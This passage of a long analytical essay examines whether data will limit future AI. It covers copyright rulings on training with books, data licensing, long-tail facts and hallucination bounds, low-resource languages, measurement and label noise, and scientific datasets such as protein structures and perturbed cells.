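Books are the obvious source of better text. In 2010 Google counted about 130 million different titles. At 100,000 words each, they would hold around 17 trillion tokens, about half of DeepSeek's training set. Many exist only on paper. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded over 7 million books from pirate libraries, and a group of authors sued.

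In June 2025 the judge in that case ruled that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The settlement was compensation for piracy, not the going rate for text. At 133,000 tokens a book, it comes to over 2 cents a token, and 33 trillion tokens at that price would cost about $740 billion. If a used book costs $20 to buy and scan, a trillion tokens of books costs about $150 million, which a large developer can easily afford.

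Other American judges have reasoned differently. Two days after the ruling on Anthropic, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought that training on books without permission would be illegal in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works. Earlier in 2025, a judge in Delaware had rejected a fair-use defence from a company that used a rival's legal summaries to build its own research tool. These trial-court decisions do not bind other judges, and McCarron, in *Fracking for data*, counts some 70 ongoing lawsuits by copyright owners. Using books that a developer has bought is legally safer than using pirated ones, but a court could still rule against it because of market harm.

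The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy works that they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines since August 2026. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics, and that the exception for computer analysis does not cover memorized copies stored inside a model.

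Outsiders cannot easily check compliance. As Maynard points out, the published summaries are self-reported and unaudited, and they do not identify individual works. A coalition of 38 organizations of creators and rights holders has complained that it cannot use the summaries to enforce its members' rights. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

### Paying for text

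Some owners license their text to AI companies instead of suing them. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Times*, up to $250 million over five years, according to gentic.news. By early 2024 Reddit had signed data licences worth $203 million, though the volunteers who wrote the posts received nothing. In their EU summaries, Meta, OpenAI and xAI report using licensed data along with data from their own crawlers and their users.

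Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 suggests that a developer can be fairly strict about sources and still build a strong model. Microsoft describes the training data as written by people and appropriately licensed. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* lists synthetic data only for later training stages and for sorting and labelling the pretraining data. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that the model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. But the company does not name its data suppliers, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the text came with the owners' consent.

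Epoch AI argued in 2024 that copyright would not greatly reduce the total amount of text, because most of it belongs to individuals who can't prove that a developer used their work or can't afford to sue. Large publishers can afford to sue, but they can also sell licences. Epoch expected the loss to fall mainly on books and reputable news. Later evidence fits this view, because the big settlement and the largest licences concern those sources. For a superintelligence, losing them could matter more than losing a much larger number of ordinary web pages.

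### What the 180 zettabytes are

IFP instead looks for data beyond the public web. It argues that the world has digitized 180 zettabytes and that AI developers lack access to data, not data itself. But that total appears to be the amount created or copied in a year, not the amount stored. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that the world "created, captured, or replicated" 33 zettabytes in a year. At 27% annual growth, that would reach about 180 zettabytes in 2025, so IFP's figure is almost certainly a later value in the same series.

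Because the total includes replicated data, a film that a million people stream counts a million times. IDC, which publishes the series, estimated in 2020 that there were about nine copies for every original byte, and that less than 2% of the data created that year was still in storage the next. If those proportions still hold, about 18 of the 180 zettabytes are original data, and less than 4 of the 180 are still stored a year later. *Stages of data gathering for AI training*, by andyx, roughly estimates the capacity of all data centres at under 11 zettabytes, far too little to hold 180.

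Much of what remains must be video. The network company Sandvine found that video made up about two thirds of internet traffic in 2022, and security cameras record continuously even when nothing happens. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion seconds of public video. If someone spoke at 150 words a minute throughout, the transcripts would come to 33 trillion tokens, no more than DeepSeek has already used. A model might learn other things from video, but transcribing it would not provide a huge new supply of text.

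Even 4 zettabytes are 20 million times the largest training set on IFP's list, so the "million times more data" in the essay's title is true of bytes. For text, the factor is only about 100. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and other closed platforms hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, and private messages another quadrillion. Adding a high estimate for the indexed web brings the total to 3 quadrillion tokens, or at most 18 petabytes. Using all of it would delay the exhaustion of text by about a year and a half. Developers are unlikely to get all of it, because competing companies control the platforms, and training on people's private messages would seriously violate their privacy.

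### Attribution-based control

Most of IFP's case concerns records that organizations need for their work, such as hospital files and factory sensor readings. Owners rarely share these, which IFP attributes to the economics of selling data. Someone who sells a copy of a dataset loses control of it. Any buyer could then compete with the seller by reselling the data or using it to build a rival product, so keeping it private is usually safer.

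IFP's remedy is attribution-based control, a standard AI systems would have to meet. Data owners could decide which of a system's answers their data supports, and users could decide which sources contribute to the answers they get. A hospital might allow its records to support answers about drug reactions but not about insurance prices, and would be paid each time they were used for one.

To make this possible, the system has to keep each owner's contribution separate. The simplest way is to leave the records in the hospital's own database and let the model search them when a question comes in. The hospital could also train a small part of the model on its own computers, and the full system would use that part only with permission. Privacy technology would protect both sides. Enclaves are sealed-off areas of a chip that keep data hidden even from the machine's owner. Homomorphic encryption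 lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Differential privacy adds random noise, which makes it hard to tell from the output whether a particular patient's file was in the data.

IFP says these methods add about as much computing as encryption adds to ordinary websites. That is plausible for enclaves, but for large models, calculating on encrypted numbers is still several orders of magnitude slower than calculating on unencrypted ones. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result, which makes it hard to learn from one patient with an unusual disease, even though that patient may be the best reason to want the hospital's files.

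Separating contributions is harder for skills than for facts. When an answer uses a fact from a particular record, a system can identify the record, charge for it, and stop using it if the owner withdraws permission. But if training on a million records made a model slightly better at diagnosis in general, there is no clean way to measure how much each record contributed or to remove its effect. IFP cites a method called Git Re-Basin as proof that developers can merge separately trained models without loss, but the method's tests used small image classifiers. IFP also accepts that nobody has yet combined the parts into a working system, and asks the US defence research agency DARPA to fund one.

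Attribution-based control therefore looks less promising for data used to train a system than for data the system consults after training, such as a hospital's records of how thousands of patients responded to a rare combination of drugs.

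## Small languages, unwritten culture and rare facts

Doubling the text in a training set would add far fewer new facts than it already contains, because new pages mostly repeat what older ones say. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many documents in each of five English datasets could support the answers to a large set of trivia questions. Although different teams had built the datasets, ranking the questions by number of supporting documents gave nearly the same order in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. This is partly because several of the datasets draw on the same web pages. Even so, a fact that is rare in one big collection is usually rare in the others, so it is harder to collect a wider range of facts than to collect more text.

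### Facts that few documents mention

To find documents relevant to the question of where the poet Dante was born, for example, Kandpal's team had a program look for those that mention both Dante and Florence. The counts are rough. In a check of 300 such documents, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Still, accuracy clearly rose with the count. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when the program counted around 10 relevant documents, and over 55% when it counted 10,000.

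People who had the right passage in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare questions are not simply harder. The team also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the sampled questions that had many relevant documents to remove, while both models did badly on those that had few.

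On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. On that trend, matching human accuracy would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, about 600,000 times as many as DeepSeek's largest model has. This forecast is now outdated. It extrapolates by almost seven orders of magnitude from one family of 2022 models, and newer models contain much more knowledge.

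AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business, gives an idea of how much more. Its net score rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals, so zero means as many right as wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 4.8 on 6,000 questions, with only three models above zero. A year later, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a top score of 54, even though the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Even the model with the most correct answers got only 68% of the questions right.

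*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) sorts 1,400 questions into seven tiers of obscurity. The hardest tier includes questions about the work of computer scientists whose papers have only 10 to 50 citations. The best models answered about 22% to 28% of this tier correctly. These scores are hard to interpret because the tier consists mostly of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading model, had got wrong, and because some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

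Li's comparisons across models are more informative. Among 93 open models, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the average score across all tiers by 16 percentage points, but raised the score on the hardest tier by only about 2. Models of a given size did not become significantly better at the test between 2023 and 2026, although they improved quickly at reasoning. Li thinks this is because a better training method can fit a skill into fewer parameters, but a model still has to store each fact, such as the year a particular contest began. Studies that Li cites estimate that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The birthdays of everyone alive, which come to 68 billion bits without the names, would therefore take up 17 to 34 billion parameters, or 1% to 2% of DeepSeek's largest model.

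Sometimes a model has stored a fact but cannot produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Given the text that leads up to each fact, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95% to 98% of them. But when asked about the same facts in ordinary questions, with different wordings and with the roles reversed, the models failed on 25% to 33% unless they could reason first. Models were only a few percentage points less likely to store rare facts than popular ones, but often more than 25 points less likely to recall them. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not state directly.

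Developers could therefore get more out of the data they already have. It is unclear how much more they could get for very obscure facts, because everything in this test comes from Wikipedia, which developers are particularly likely to include in training. A model may never have stored a fact whose only record is one local obituary.

### Facts that appear only once

A certain rate of error on such facts follows from statistics alone. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate last Tuesday, from systematic ones, such as 572 being less than 120,523. A learner can work out systematic facts from rules but has to find arbitrary ones in the data.

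Their theorem concerns calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things happen. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, for example, it rains on 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because probabilities that are consistently too high or too low increase the loss.

A training set never contains every fact that could come up. The share of its statements whose fact appears only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next new statement will contain an unseen fact. This works because if one of those statements were removed and treated as new, its fact would be missing from the rest of the set. The method goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model has to give about this much probability to plausible statements it has never seen. If the facts are arbitrary, the model can't tell the true statements from the false ones,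 and nearly all of that probability goes to false ones because they are far more numerous.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With N training examples, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of examples whose question appears just once with an answer, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. Suppose a model learns from 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then s is 0.2, m is 364 and the third term is about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model would give a wrong date at least

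0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 18%

of the time, if people come up in questions as often as they do in the data.

More data of the same kind may not lower this figure. Kalai and Vempala point out that when item frequencies follow a power law, the share of items that appear exactly once often stays roughly constant as the sample grows. A larger web crawl includes second mentions of some facts, but it also adds new facts that are mentioned only once.

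The theorem applies only to calibrated models, and it gives no reason to expect errors on systematic facts or on facts that appear many times. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a fixed database of answers, which otherwise outputs "I don't know", would never state a falsehood. Training after pretraining can move a model toward this behavior. They attribute the persistence of errors partly to benchmarks, because nine of the ten popular ones they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

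Models got much better during 2026 at declining questions they couldn't answer correctly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported in April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 57% of the AA-Omniscience questions right, more than any other model at the time. It answered 86% of the remaining questions wrongly instead of declining, or 37% of all the questions. By November, Artificial Analysis listed a rate of only 4% for Gemini 4 Argon on the revised test. Declining prevents a false answer but doesn't give the user the missing fact.

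A search can supply a rare fact that a model has not learned. Kandpal's team found that adding three paragraphs from Wikipedia to a question helped most on rare facts. In HalluHard, a 2026 test of conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, web search cut the error rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from about 60% to about 30%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. On research questions, search cut the share of citations to sources that do not exist from 38.6% to 7%. Cases in which an existing source did not support what the model attributed to it fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Search is probably the best remedy for rare facts, but it works only if somebody has recorded the fact where the system can reach it, which nobody has done for most of the world's languages and much of its culture.

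### Text in 7,000 languages

People speak over 7,000 languages, and the web represents them very unevenly. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl with its share of the world's speakers.

| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
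| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

Japanese has about 22 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic, one of the world's largest languages. Smaller languages are much worse off.

*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the largest open collection of multilingual text, built from 7.2 petabytes of web archives. The collection has 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, and 16 trillion of those tokens are English. French has 584 billion, Finnish 73 billion and Basque 3.2 billion, so the Basque part is a ten-thousandth the size of DeepSeek's training set. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), which describes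 the previous release, lists 71 billion words of Dutch, 87 million of Māori and 390,000 of Nuer, a language of South Sudan and Ethiopia. A child who hears 30,000 words a day hears as many words in two weeks as the Nuer collection contains.

FineWeb2 has less text but many more languages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) sorted the non-English pages of nearly 100 Common Crawl snapshots into 1,868 language-script combinations. Only 203 of these have at least 10,000 documents, which is under 3% of the number of living languages. Based on figures in *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, fifteen languages supply over 80% of the documents.

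Most of the small collections also cover very little. In 70% of the 1,868 combinations, more than half of the documents come from sites devoted to the Bible or from Wikipedia and related sites. Some of the text is in the wrong language because the programs that identify languages confuse small languages with larger relatives. Before extra filtering, the larger language sometimes made up over 90% of the text labelled as the smaller one. Fluent readers who checked samples of HPLT 3.0 found that most of the "Bosnian" documents were in Serbian. That mistake does limited harm because the two languages are so close, but the same error would ruin a collection for a language with few speakers and a dominant neighbour.

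Measuring how much worse models do in these languages is hard. Many tests in languages other than English are machine translations, and some still contain English words. A translated test also covers the same topics as the original, so a model could do well on an American civics exam in Swahili and know nothing about how a Tanzanian village council works. Penedo's team examined 197 tests in nine languages and found only 84 that gave a reliable signal early in training. Oepen and colleagues assembled tests for nine European languages, emphasizing tasks that speakers wrote in the language itself, but used them to compare datasets rather than to measure how much worse models do in each language than in English. Most small languages have no test, so developers can't tell how large the gap is.

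### What carries over between languages

One optimistic view is that small languages need little data, because a model that has learned to reason in English only has to learn new words and grammar. Speech recognition offers good evidence for this. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Meta that transcribes more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier system could handle. Someone who speaks another language can give it a few recordings with transcripts, and it will transcribe new speech in that language reasonably well without further training, though not as well as it would with full training. The system needs so little data for a new language only because it has already learned from an enormous and varied body of speech in other languages.

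Facts and social norms can carry over from one language to another, since a translator can put any English fact into Basque. Oepen and colleagues machine-translate high-quality English documents on a large scale to make training text for languages that lack it. A model could learn chemistry in Basque this way, but it would not learn what a Basque family serves after a funeral unless someone had written that down in a language the model had learned from.

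The distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts explains most of the disagreement. Grammar, logic and the relation between sounds and letters follow patterns, many of which languages share, so a model needs only enough data to learn how the new language differs. The name of a local river spirit follows no pattern, so a model can't infer it from any amount of English text. Norms fall somewhere in between. A system could correctly guess that a community respects its elders, because most do, and still not know that a son-in-law there must never address his wife's mother directly. A model also may not reliably recall in one language a fact it learned in another. Models often fail when a question reverses the roles in a sentence they can complete, so a similar failure across languages would not be surprising.

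Bible translations are nearly ideal for learning a language by comparison, because they have the same content in every language. For the same reason, they contain almost nothing about the people who speak it, so a model trained on a Nuer Bible would learn some of the Nuer language and a lot about ancient Israel, but very little about the Nuer people.

### Books and archives

Some of the missing culture is already on paper. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes 242 billion tokens from just under a million out-of-copyright volumes in Harvard Library's collections. Google had scanned them years earlier for Google Books, but Harvard, Google and the digital library HathiTrust still had to work together to prepare them for AI training, with money from Microsoft and OpenAI. After scanning, someone still has to obtain the files, correct the text that software has recognized from old print, remove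 duplicates and establish which books are free to use.

One of the world's great libraries thus added text equal to less than 1% of DeepSeek's training set. Its volumes average about 250,000 tokens, nearly twice the 133,000 assumed earlier for a typical book. If all 130 million titles that Google counted in 2010 were as long as Harvard's, they would hold about 32 trillion tokens, roughly as much as DeepSeek used. That total is probably too high, since a research library's old volumes are not typical, but it suggests that the earlier figure of 17 trillion could be too low by a factor of up to two.

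Most documents in archives, unlike books in libraries, exist in only one copy. A parish register or a bundle of court papers may be the only record of the people in it. Digitizing such papers would fill gaps in coverage, but it would mainly add facts that appear once, which models learn badly from training. An AI system would gain more from being able to search the archive than from training on the same pages mixed into trillions of tokens, although training on them would still help it learn old handwriting, legal customs and ways of speaking.

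### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Many small languages are mainly spoken, with few written resources and no standard spelling. Keren and colleagues point out that recordings of folktales and political speeches in these languages remain raw audio that nobody can search. Speech recognition is one of the more promising ways to widen coverage because it can turn such recordings into text.

The supply of recordings is still small. Meta and its partners have released transcribed speech in over 300 languages, with an average of 10 hours for each. At 150 words a minute, 10 hours is 90,000 words, or about one book. An earlier dataset covers over 4,000 languages, but most of it is religious. A recorder carried by one Nuer speaker for two weeks could pick up as many words as the Nuer text in the HPLT collection. Recordings are scarce because too few people make and transcribe them, and because everyone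 within earshot has to agree to be recorded.

Craft knowledge is harder to collect, because the people who have it may never have put it into words. A potter can feel when clay is too wet without being able to state a rule, and a written account of the work would leave out most of what an apprentice learns by touch. Local knowledge, such as which well turns bad after heavy rain, is easier to state, but only a few people may have had a reason to learn it.

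Gaps of this kind would matter wherever the best human experts are local people. For example, an AI system could be worse than a village elder at settling a dispute over grazing rights. The gaps would not stop it from outdoing people in mathematics, physics or engineering.

### Who decides what to record

The people who hold this knowledge may not want it in a training set. Keren and colleagues report that concerns about the ownership of languages have led some researchers to avoid working on small languages. The fear is that outside institutions will take recordings, build products from them and give nothing useful back. Under the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, Indigenous peoples should benefit collectively from data about them and have authority over its use. These principles go further than copyright, which usually belongs to an individual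 or a company, expires, and does not protect a traditional story with no known author.

Keren's team argues that staying away also does harm, because young people have one more reason to stop using their own language if dictation, subtitles and search work only in dominant ones. Meta worked with local organizations that recruited and paid native speakers, and it released the models so that communities can add their languages themselves. This answers part of the objection, but a community can't control what other people do with a public model, and a speaker who agrees to be recorded doesn't necessarily have the right to consent for everyone who shares the language.

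A community may restrict some of its knowledge, such as by reserving certain songs for particular ceremonies or teaching the uses of a plant only to people it trusts not to misuse it. A separate archive under the community's control would suit such material better than training on it, and IFP's attribution-based control is designed for this kind of arrangement. If the community refuses even that, a system that respects its wishes has to leave the material out, and its coverage will be incomplete.

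## Scientific data and how accurate it must be

Unlike folktales and craft knowledge, which people know before anyone records them, the toxicity of a new compound is unknown until someone measures it, and each compound needs its own measurement. Inductive (2026), a company that predicts the properties of drug candidates, says that chemistry data is scarce because it comes from costly experiments requiring weeks to months of expert work. The company has an interest in saying this because it sells predictions based on pooled data. But the blind test it won in November 2026, against more than 270 entrants, covered only 750 compounds, which gives an idea of how much data such fields work with.

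Every measurement also contains some error. Whether more data can make up for that depends on the kind of error.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Random errors are as likely to be too high as too low, so they tend to cancel. If a single reading has a typical random error of σ, the average of n independent readings has a typical error of

σ/√n.

If a thermometer's readings scatter by 0.5 degrees, averaging 25 readings reduces the random error to 0.1 degrees, and averaging 2,500 reduces it to 0.01 degrees. Each tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as much data.

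Suppose the thermometer also reads 0.2 degrees too high every time. This is a systematic error, and averaging does nothing to it. With a systematic error of b, the typical total error is

√(b² + σ²/n),

which is 0.22 degrees after 25 readings, 0.2002 after 2,500 and still 0.2 after a billion. The only remedy is a better thermometer, or a comparison with one that is known to be right.

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, found a striking real case. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week on whether American adults had received a COVID-19 vaccine. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, with a margin of error too small to see on a chart. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by only 4 points. The team breaks the error of a survey down exactly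 as

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ,

where N is the size of the population, n is the number of responses, σ is how much the answers vary, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. With about 255 million adults, the square root comes to 32, and σ is about 0.49 when a little over half of people are vaccinated. A correlation of just 0.011 is then enough to produce an error of 17 points. A random sample with the same typical error would need only (0.49/0.17)² ≈ 8 people.

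*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the survey's designers, argues that no single number can determine whether data suits every purpose. For deciding which regions need resources, it puts the survey's effective size at thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. The reply has a point, since a constant error does not distort a trend or a comparison, but this survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May. Its ranking of the states by vaccination rate agreed poorly with official figures in March and fairly well in May.

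Web pages and published papers are not a random sample of what is true, so a model trained on them has the same problem on a larger scale. More data from the same sources makes the model more confident but not more accurate.

### When labels are wrong

Much scientific data consists of yes-or-no labels, such as whether a compound is toxic or a scan shows a tumour. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains how much it costs a learner if a fraction η of the labels is wrong at random. Suppose a hypothesis is mistaken in a share R of cases. It disagrees with a label when the hypothesis is wrong and the label right, or the other way round, so its rate of disagreement is

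(1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R.

Better hypotheses still disagree with the data less often, so learning remains possible, but the differences between their disagreement rates are multiplied by 1 − 2η, where η is the fraction of labels that are wrong. If 40% of labels are wrong, a perfect hypothesis disagrees with 40% of them and one that is mistaken in 5% of cases disagrees with 41%, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 percentage points to 1. Random error falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many examples.

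In general, the number of examples grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Diochnos proves that a learner choosing among H hypotheses will, with probability at least 1 − δ, pick one that is mistaken in less than a share ε of cases if it has

m ≥ 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples. The table applies this to about a million hypotheses (2²⁰), with ε at 5% and δ at 1%.

| Wrong labels | 1/(1 − 2η)² | Sufficient examples |
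|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 24,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 43,000 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 96,000 |
| 40% | 25 | 383,000 |
| 45% | 100 | 1.5 million |
| 50% | infinite | no number is enough |

Tighter proofs lower the totals but leave the factor in the middle column unchanged. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower limit on the number of examples needed that contains the same factor. The limit holds even for learners with quantum computers, so a superintelligence could not avoid it by being clever.

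A superintelligent system could still spend its money well by choosing when to relabel cases and when to collect new ones. If three experts, each wrong 20% of the time, label every case independently and the majority decides, the error rate falls to about 10%. The learner then needs 1.6 times as many cases as it would with perfect labels, instead of 2.8 times, but 4.8 times as many labels, because each case needs three. Relabelling is worth the money when finding a new case costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling one. This is usually the case for patients with a rare disease, but not for photographs of cats.

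Deliberate errors are much worse than random ones. Diochnos shows that if an adversary can replace whole examples, no learner can guarantee an error rate of ε once the share of corrupted data reaches ε/(1 + ε). To be right 95% of the time in the worst case, a learner could tolerate less than 4.8% corrupted data, however much data it had in total. Fabricated papers could be this kind of error if their authors chose carefully enough what to invent.

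### Protein structures

A small archive can be enough if it is accurate and covers its subject well. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Biologists find the shape by experiment, for example by aiming X-rays at a crystal of the protein, and since 1971 they have deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It held about 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 predicted many shapes almost as accurately as experiments did. The coordinates of all these structures fit on a laptop, though replacing the structures would cost about $17 billion at the archive's usual estimate of $100,000 each.

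AlphaFold also relied on genetic sequences, which are cheap to collect. For each protein, it searches databases for similar sequences from other species. If two positions in the protein chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably in contact once the protein has folded. AlphaFold learned to interpret these paired changes by training on the expensive structures, and could then use them to predict the structures of proteins that nobody had crystallized.

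Few fields have a dataset comparable to the Protein Data Bank. Journals required researchers to deposit their structures there as a condition of publication, the entries share one format, and a blind competition had tested predictions since 1994. Predicting protein structure was also an unusually well-defined problem, because many proteins have one main shape, so a prediction can be checked against a measurement.

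### What a general model can do with existing knowledge

In November 2026 OpenAI tested how far a general-purpose model could get in protein design, normally the work of specialized systems. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how the company gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and asked it to design small proteins that would attach to them. GPT-6.2 wrote code to generate the shapes of the new proteins. A specialized model then proposed amino acid sequences for those shapes, and other specialized models helped choose which candidates to make.

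According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), the research company Onava tested 322 proteins designed by GPT-6 in the lab, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound their targets. The number that bound ranged from 18 for IL-17A, an immune signal, to one for TrkA. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported higher rates, although OpenAI points out that rates depend on how strictly a team filters its candidates and what it counts as binding. GPT-6 did better on easier tasks. When it had to change the three loops that each of six small antibodies uses to grip its target, 128 of 182 redesigns still bound.

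The result shows that a model trained mostly for other purposes has learned enough chemistry and biology to make useful proposals in a field with few experts. It is less clear how much of this is understanding. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarizes a report in *Nature*, cites scientists who suspect that some results reproduce training data. OpenAI's best answer is that, for one new shape, the model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding.

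Nearly nine in ten designs still failed, and the model could not predict which ones. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, an earlier account of the company's work in biology, says that purely computational tests are often of limited value for protein models. The outcomes of 322 laboratory tests with a 10.9% success rate carry about 160 bits of information, or 20 bytes, which is tiny compared with a training set. No amount of text could have supplied these results, because nobody had ever made the proteins.

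### Genomes and cells

Genomes are among the cheapest scientific data to collect, since reading a human genome now costs a few hundred dollars. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs from across the tree of life. At 2 bits each, that is about 2.3 terabytes. The collection is large and accurate, but it mostly lacks variants that natural selection removed, such as those that killed their carriers. A sequence alone also doesn't show what it does in a living cell.

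To learn how one gene affects others, biologists switch it off in many cells and then count the RNA molecules in each cell, which shows how active the other genes are. A "virtual cell" is a model that predicts the result without the experiment. Myllia Biotechnology, which sells such data, reports that the Arc Institute's State model was trained on nearly 170 million cells that were only observed and over 100 million that researchers had disturbed in some way, from 70 cell lines. The drug company Xaira Therapeutics built a dataset of 25.6 million disturbed cells in seven contexts.

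These numbers are small next to the number of possible experiments. People have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which makes roughly 200 million pairs. The Arc Institute used 1,000 cells per experiment for its 2025 competition. At that rate, testing every pair in one type of cell would take 200 billion cells. Testing drugs, doses, combinations of three genes and other cell types would take even more.

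The measurements are also noisy. Cellular Intelligence, a biotechnology company, co-led a study of more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels, and found that performance depends on the logarithm of the measurement noise. Many current methods capture fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell. The company concludes that better measurements may help more than additional cells in applications that need an accurate picture of individual cells. Models of protein sequences, however, performed well at the error rates of modern sequencing. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reports that the effects of the same disturbance often differ between independent experiments, and averaging over more cells from one laboratory would not remove these differences.

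### How well virtual cells predict

The early results were poor. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven models on experiments that increased the activity of two genes at once. Adding up the effects of changing each gene separately gave a lower error than any of the models. For changes to single genes that were not in the training data, no model was consistently better than predicting the average effect every time.

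In the same tests, pretraining on atlases of undisturbed cells helped only a little, while a simple linear model pretrained on data from other interventions was the most accurate of all. This suggests that the missing data was data from interventions, which fits the distinction between seeing and doing. The comparison covered only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, most of them cancerous.

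The problem was hard to see in some published scores. Switching off one gene usually changes the activity of tens to hundreds of others and leaves thousands alone, so a prediction that nothing happens looks very accurate. Gao (2026), in *The Delta Gap*, found that predictions from GEARS, a widely used model, had a correlation of 0.977 with the measured activity of all genes but only 0.076 with the changes. Predicting the average change every time gave a correlation of 0.267 with the changes. Training the model to predict changes, with further corrections, raised its score to 0.218. This was still below the simple method, though the improved model was better at picking out the genes that responded most. Gao also reports that the improved model transfers to a second cell line, but Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues list the cells in that dataset as K562, the line the model had trained on, so the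 result is probably not evidence about new kinds of cell.

Deep learning does better on some other measures. *VCBench* (2026) notes that scores designed around the specific response to a disturbance can show advantages of complex models, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the question open. In Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the organizers of an annual competition report clear progress in telling the effects of different genes apart, but no consistent advantage over naive methods across all the measures.

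The 2026 competition was harder because entrants received data only on undisturbed cells from new cell lines and had to predict the effects of turning down 300 genes, nearly all of which had already been tested in other cells. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that many cells that matter in medicine are rare, do not grow outside the body or change when they leave their tissue, so a useful model has to predict responses in cells that nobody can experiment on.

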